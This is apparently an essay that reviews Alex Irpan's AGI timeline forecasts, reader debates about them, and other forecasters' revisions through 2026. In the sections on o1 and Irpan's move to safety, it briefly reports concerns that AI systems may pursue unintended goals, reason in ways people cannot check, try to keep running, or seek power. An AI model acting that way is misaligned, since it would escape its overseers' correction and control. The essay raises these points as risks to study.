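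Scaling might also become too difficult to manage. Meta's language model OPT was disappointing, and its team published a log of their problems, including a mysterious fault they traced to an accidental software upgrade. Irpan thought such problems were unlikely to stop progress, though he admitted he had no specific argument, and he compared them to those of the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. The comparison is weak because both projects are famous for having succeeded.

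He took the lack of physical data more seriously. His definition of AGI includes physical work, and most training data consists of text and images rather than records of physical action. He thought a system could be intelligent without physical experience but probably needed it to perform well at real tasks. Once again he hoped that models could generate the missing data. He had worked on the problem himself, helping lead AutoRT, a project partly meant to collect more robot data. He said he would much rather have "a dumb physical assistant than a superintelligent software assistant", because the second worried him more.

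### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, tested a part of Irpan's argument that he had covered briefly. In January he had expected search, in which a program explores many possibilities before choosing, to remain a reliable fallback for anyone with spare compute. But he didn't know whether language models were good enough to guide it, and it took a lot of compute. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, had used 16 chips for training and 1,000 for playing against itself. He also thought it was hard to justify looking for better reinforcement learning algorithms when the same compute could go into more ordinary training.

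OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, Irpan wrote that this let developers put more compute into answering a question as well as into training the model. He admitted that he had read an early study of the trade-off between the two, by the hobbyist Andy Jones, and had failed to follow up on it. Jones found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with a tenth of the training compute if it used 15 times as much compute while playing. Irpan redrew one of Jones's curves on linear axes and compared the trade-off to spending a million dollars on training to save one cent per answer.

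But after a hundred million answers, the cents also add up to a million dollars, and a popular chatbot reaches that many answers quickly. Irpan's January argument for training small models longer depended on this kind of heavy use. The extra thinking saves money mainly on hard questions that people ask rarely, such as research problems. Irpan also warned that Hex is an ideal case, because the program can determine with certainty who has won, and he suspected that the exchange rate was several orders of magnitude worse for messier problems.

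By then Irpan was working on an AI safety team, and o1 both excited and worried him. He guessed that a system trained mostly by imitating people, with a little reinforcement learning at the end, was 5 to 50 times more likely to pursue the goals its developers intend than an equally capable one trained mostly by reinforcement learning and search. Users had reported that o1's reasoning sometimes switched to Chinese or Sanskrit, and he feared that training mostly by reinforcement learning and search would make models' reasoning harder for people to check. He didn't connect this worry to his timeline. In January he had expected somebody to push ahead with scaling regardless of safety concerns.

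### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Irpan had asked critics to tell him when scaling hit a wall, rather than explain why it should. By 2026, it had not. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times as fast after reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Wiblin also describes how short timelines spread early in 2025, before forecasts lengthened again in the second half of the year.

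The idea that models could learn from their own output has held up where a computer can check the result. Wiblin credits much of the progress in coding to training in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program tests each attempt. The training then reinforces whatever led to success. This is close to the self-play that Irpan imagined, except that the score comes from a real test instead of a reward model. Wiblin adds that the amount of feedback a task provides seems to be the best single predictor of how fast AI improves at it. This is good evidence for Irpan's argument in programming, but much weaker evidence that models can supply the data for work whose quality only people can judge.

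The same limit affects measurements of AI at work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. By July 2026, the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. But Wiblin notes that these tasks are clearly specified and that the people in the comparison are new to the code. Someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is also that a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks never completes about a third of them, however often it tries. Wiblin also found that models still struggled with messier jobs, such as managing a real café and shop in experiments that involved dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

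The remaining weaknesses matter because Irpan sets the threshold for AGI at 95%. If physical tasks made up a fifth of all paid work, a system that matched people at everything else would reach 80%, and would still have to match them at three-quarters of the physical work to count as AGI.

Most of the forecasts that became shorter in 2026 exclude physical work. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median is 11 years earlier than Irpan's, partly because his definition is easier to meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that many people shortened their timelines in November after a METR report on AI research. He saw a substantial chance that a system able to take over AI research or do all digital tasks would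 arrive in 2027, and he listed the time until AI affects the physical world as a separate question.

In a debate that same month, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's figure is still twice the 10% that Irpan had given AGI by the same deadline, though the two forecasters weren't asked about physical work. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he expected AI to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be a large advance for robot learning, but it is far from matching people at most manual jobs.

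Irpan gave no new dates in the o1 post or in his next two anniversary posts. In *ten years*, Irpan (2025) wrote about blogging and video games. In *eleven years*, Irpan (2026) noticed with some dismay that most of his posts that year had been about AI, which he saw continuing "without obvious signs of slowing down". He added that model misbehaviour didn't feel handled.

Without a new forecast, the 2024 one can be updated only for the time that has passed. If its 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is spread evenly over 2024 to 2028, the absence of AGI by December 2026 lowers that chance to about 4%, and the chance by 2035 to 20%. The evidence since 2024 on software and research supports higher figures, but the evidence on physical work gives much less reason to raise them.

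## How readers received and used the forecasts

Readers discussed the 2020 forecast in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Alex Irpan: "My AI Timelines Have Sped Up"* (2020). They questioned his definition of AGI and objected that his dates spread the probability oddly over time and were too late for someone who expected so much from compute.

### The shape of the forecast

One reader found it "a bit weird" to give AGI a 10% chance over the next 15 years and a 40% chance over the ten years after that. The reader thought this implied strong beliefs about how the next 20 years would go, and that the chance for the first 15 should have been substantially higher. Another reader noticed that the 2015 forecast had been more extreme, with 40% in a five-year window. Irpan had criticised that window himself, but the first reader thought he hadn't corrected it enough.

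The table gives the average yearly increase in the probability of AGI, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Up to the 10% date | Between the 10% and 50% dates | Between the 50% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 0.7 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2.1 up to the 25% date, then 2.5 | 1.6 |

The bulge in the middle was half as high in 2020 as in 2015, and it was gone by 2024. But the averages make the 2020 forecast look stranger than it is, because Irpan gave only three dates and a smooth curve through them would rise gradually. People often model waiting times with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. A lognormal curve through Irpan's 10% and 50% dates from 2020 would reach 90% in about 2062, eight years before his 90% date. For the 2015 dates, the gap is 14 years. So the stronger part of the objection is that 10% by 2035 was too low.

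Irpan later moved his forecast in the direction this reader wanted, to a 25% chance by 2035, but there is no evidence that the discussion persuaded him. He doesn't mention it in his 2024 post, where he attributes the change to the success of scaling. In August 2024, he wrote that he had no LessWrong account, though he read posts from the site that people sent him.

### Compute and the 2035 date

Another reader was surprised that Irpan credited compute with 65% of progress but gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2035. The reader expected that by then a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much compute and training budgets would be 1,000 times larger. Together these would multiply training compute by 20,000 to 100,000.

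The objection doesn't work, because compute's share of progress doesn't determine how much progress AGI needs. Suppose progress comes in tenfold steps and compute provides 65% of them. If AGI is seven steps away, compute has to provide about 4.6, and by the reader's figures it would provide between 4.3 and 5 by 2035. If AGI is 14 steps away, compute has to provide 9.1 and would be only about halfway there by then. Even in the first case, researchers would have to find better algorithms worth about two and a half steps.

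The reader guessed that Irpan was giving the human brain's computing power too much credit, but Irpan had not said how much compute AGI would need, based on the brain or anything else. Without such a threshold, readers couldn't check whether the share of progress he attributed to compute fitted his dates. His argument that a larger share means an earlier AGI has no threshold either.

### The forecasting thread

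An employee of Ought, which was developing a forecasting tool called Elicit, used the tool to plot Irpan's dates. Elicit users enter a probability for each range of years, and the tool draws the curve. The employee said the plot made the odd shape of Irpan's forecast much more obvious. Another reader suspected that many people would revise their timelines if they saw them plotted, and others proposed a thread for doing this.

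In *Forecasting Thread* (2020), Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace asked people to post their own curves and used Irpan's 2015 and 2020 forecasts as the example. In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Ngo (2020) combined the fourteen forecasts people posted, giving more weight to those with more reader votes. The combined median was June 2047, two years later than Irpan's. The most likely date was November 2033, in a period to which Irpan had given less than one percentage point a year. The participants roughly agreed with him about the median but thought an early arrival more likely.

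These figures are rough because the organisers hadn't defined AGI precisely. One participant required a system that made no "silly" mistakes, and another forecast "transformative AI" instead. In the *Forecasting Thread*, someone else wrote that a world in which separate AI services did most useful work would count as never developing AGI, though a similar world might well count as having AGI under Irpan's definition.

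Readers' methods varied as much as their definitions. A user called datscilly started from the rule that things have a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as they already have. AI research was 64 years old, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so the rule gave a median of another 64 years. Datscilly combined this with a much earlier range, 2028 to 2045, for the case where current machine learning was enough. Ethan Perez instead split the route from current methods to AGI into three stages and gave them chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, for a combined chance of 1/4.

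Two participants changed their forecasts in the comments, and Ngo knew of several other people who had changed theirs elsewhere. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, had given a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI on their own. After another user called this very optimistic, he cut the figure to 15%, which also covered catastrophes that would end AI research. He also raised his estimate of the chance that current work would lead to AGI fairly soon, from 10% to 20%.

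Ngo calculated a mixture of Perez's forecast and datscilly's, which moved Perez's median from 2046 to 2040. Perez accepted it but worried that it might count some routes to AGI twice. Plotting the forecasts also introduced mistakes. Pace put some probability in the wrong range of years, and Elicit's smoothing gave Perez's curve a decline he hadn't intended. A few people changed their minds after comparing forecasts in the thread, but it's unclear how much of this was due to the plots and how much to the arguments posted with them.

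### Readership

The forecasts were unusually popular for Irpan's blog. In *Six Years*, Irpan (2021) reported 12,426 views for the 2020 post in its first year, about twice the total for his other eight posts that year. The 2024 post had 15,837 views by August 2024, more than anything else he had published in the previous twelve months. Across the three years covered by these counts and his 2024–25 figures, 15 of his 22 other posts had fewer than 1,000 views.

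Irpan thought his view counts depended heavily on who shared a post. He credited the website Hacker News with the 5,076 views of an article on the mathematics of the video game Super Smash Bros., but he didn't name a source of traffic for the forecast. His announcement that he was moving into AI safety got far more attention on Twitter than his other posts. He attributed this to an "alignment mafia" who promote anything that supports their views on AGI. If the same people shared the forecasts, many of the readers may already have expected AGI soon, so the number of views is a poor measure of how many people the posts persuaded.

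### Irpan's move to AI safety

In August 2024, seven months after the second forecast, Irpan announced that he had left robotics the month before to join Google DeepMind's AI safety team. He gave personal reasons first. After eight years he was one of the most senior people on the robotics team, and he wanted to see whether he could change fields. He had considered it three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle competition whose winners write the next one, and writing it took up most of his spare time.

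His research interests had also moved away from robots. He liked reinforcement learning for its potential to exceed human ability, but robots were still far below it, and researchers were getting better results by having them imitate people. He had always cared more about how an agent chooses its actions than about the hardware. He expected useful software agents to arrive before general-purpose robots, and thought he should switch early because building expertise takes time.

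Irpan chose safety because he thought a system could easily end up pursuing a different objective from the one its developers want. Developers catch such mistakes by watching closely, and he doubted that this would work for superhuman systems or for systems that produce millions of results a second. He also thought a capable enough system might try to keep running even if nobody had trained it to. To estimate the chance that AI would "wreck everything", he considered how likely transformative AI was to arrive by a given date, and how likely it then was to have goals, seek power and succeed. His estimate was about 2%, which he considered high enough to make the problem worth working on.

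His timeline was part of this reasoning, but he didn't present it as the cause of the move. He expected superhuman AI within his lifetime and thought current methods had a "low chance" of getting there, though higher than he was comfortable with. In January he had written that the scaling hypothesis was more likely to be true than not. The two statements are compatible if superhuman AI is much harder than AGI, but he sounded less confident in scaling in August than he had in January.

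Irpan wrote that people had called "10% chance in 5 years" crazy "in both directions": some thought it was too high and others too low. He believed his timeline was shorter than the general public's and longer than those of people working directly on the most advanced language models.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the 2020 thread and joined OpenAI in 2022, had a much shorter timeline. His median was 2027 in January 2024, when Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028. He later wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians over the years. The April 2026 figures below come from subtracting the shift of about 1.5 years that the group reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines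 Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't require physical work, so their medians aren't directly comparable with Irpan's.

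Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and Lifland responded partly to corrections in the group's model. In early 2026 they moved the dates earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, after adding methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

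The group complained that newspapers had misreported the changes. *The Guardian* and others implied that the group had once been confident of AGI in 2027. Some also compared 2027, which had been the most likely single year, with a newer median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the most likely year. The combined forecast from the 2020 thread had its most likely date in 2033 and its median in 2047, so the same mistake would suggest a 14-year delay even if nobody had changed their forecast.

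Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a similar complaint. During 2025 he moved his median for the full automation of AI research from about 2032 to 2034, and found that people thought he had changed his view much more than that. He then moved the other way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), raising the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times longer than those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, but the factor now seemed to be about 20. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he gave a median of early 2031, then corrected his description of his views after examining them more closely and admitted that they weren't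 very stable.

Frequent updates like these show small reversals that Irpan's posts can't, because he has published only two revisions. He wrote the first to announce that his timeline had sped up. If forecasters mostly publish when they have changed their minds a lot, their posts will leave out smaller changes and make their views look more volatile than they are.

### Predictable revisions

None of Irpan's three main dates has moved later. Some people see this one-way movement as a sign of bad reasoning, because a forecaster who knows which way new evidence will change their forecast should change it at once. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes Yudkowsky's complaint about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

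The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this goes too far. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. This person should expect to become more confident, because they have a 99% chance of going up to 100% and only a 1% chance of dropping to zero, but the average of the two outcomes is still 99%. A coherent forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The direction of the next change can still be quite predictable if a small movement one way is likely and a large movement the other way is unlikely.

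Lewis adds that forecasts of when something will happen are usually lopsided in this way. If a war could break out at any time before a deadline, its probability should fall slightly on most days and jump on the rare day when trouble starts. When forecasting the year of an event, someone who gives some probability to very late dates should usually expect their average date to move earlier, towards the most likely year, with a small chance of a large move later. Several revisions in the same direction are therefore weak evidence of a mistake. To show that someone reacts too slowly, a critic would need their record on many questions with known answers.

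Carlsmith's rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2045, and not to the median date. Under the rule, a forecaster should give at most a 50% chance that one of their probabilities will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Irpan's probability of AGI by 2045 rose from 10% in 2015 to 50% in 2020, so in 2015 he should have given at most a 20% chance that it would ever rise that far. Either the evidence surprised him a great deal or his 2015 figure was a poor summary of what he knew, and his criticism of the old dates suggests that the second is at least partly right.

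Irpan's next revision, in 2024, is easier to defend. He raised his probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%, and in 2020 he could consistently have given up to a 40% chance of making that change. Carlsmith mainly worries about people who expect AI to improve and then become alarmed when it does, because seeing it makes it feel real, and he admits to having done this himself. Irpan had a better reason to change his forecast, since much of a scenario he had called unlikely had come true. Two revisions are also too few to show a habit, since they would go the same way half the time if each were equally likely to go in either direction.

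### The influence of peers

Forecasters may also change their timelines because people around them are changing theirs. Wiblin asked whether the swings in timelines during 2025 were "vibes and mood", confusion or a response to research results. Lifland writes in his history that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. As far as he remembers, he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate on LessWrong, wondered whether his views would again depend on whom he talked to.

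Learning from other people's forecasts can be reasonable, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research soon, because if nobody there expected it, that would be good evidence against an early date. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI's help with programming is growing. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* suggested that a steady trend in someone's beliefs may come from updating repeatedly on information that isn't independent. If three colleagues shorten their timelines after reading the same result, a fourth who has also read it learns much less from their changes than if each had responded to a separate discovery.

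In the 2024 post, Irpan wrote that he was not predicting early AGI "for street cred, or to fit in". This denial is weak evidence, since people often don't notice what influences them. His numbers are somewhat better evidence that he wasn't following others. Between July 2022 and January 2024, Lifland's median fell from about 2050 to 2038, while Irpan kept his at 2045. But Irpan's colleagues worked on robots and may have had longer timelines than Lifland's, and his 10% date did move earlier, as was fashionable. ChatGPT reached him and everyone he knew at the same time, so we can't tell from his record how much it influenced him and how much they did. After the 2020 thread, Perez had suggested recording people's forecasts before they see anyone else's and again afterwards, which would be a better test.

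### How other forecasts scored

Moving with the crowd is less of a problem if the crowd is accurate, and for 2025 forecasters came fairly close on most tests of AI ability. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

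Forecasters were less accurate about the AI companies' combined revenue, which was about twice what they had expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario *AI 2027* came closer, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. But the scenario overestimated the overall pace of progress. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed.

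Irpan's forecasts contain no dated predictions about tests or revenue, so nobody can score them this way. Other forecasters' results give little reason to move his dates earlier or later, because their errors went in both directions and none concerned the physical work in his definition.
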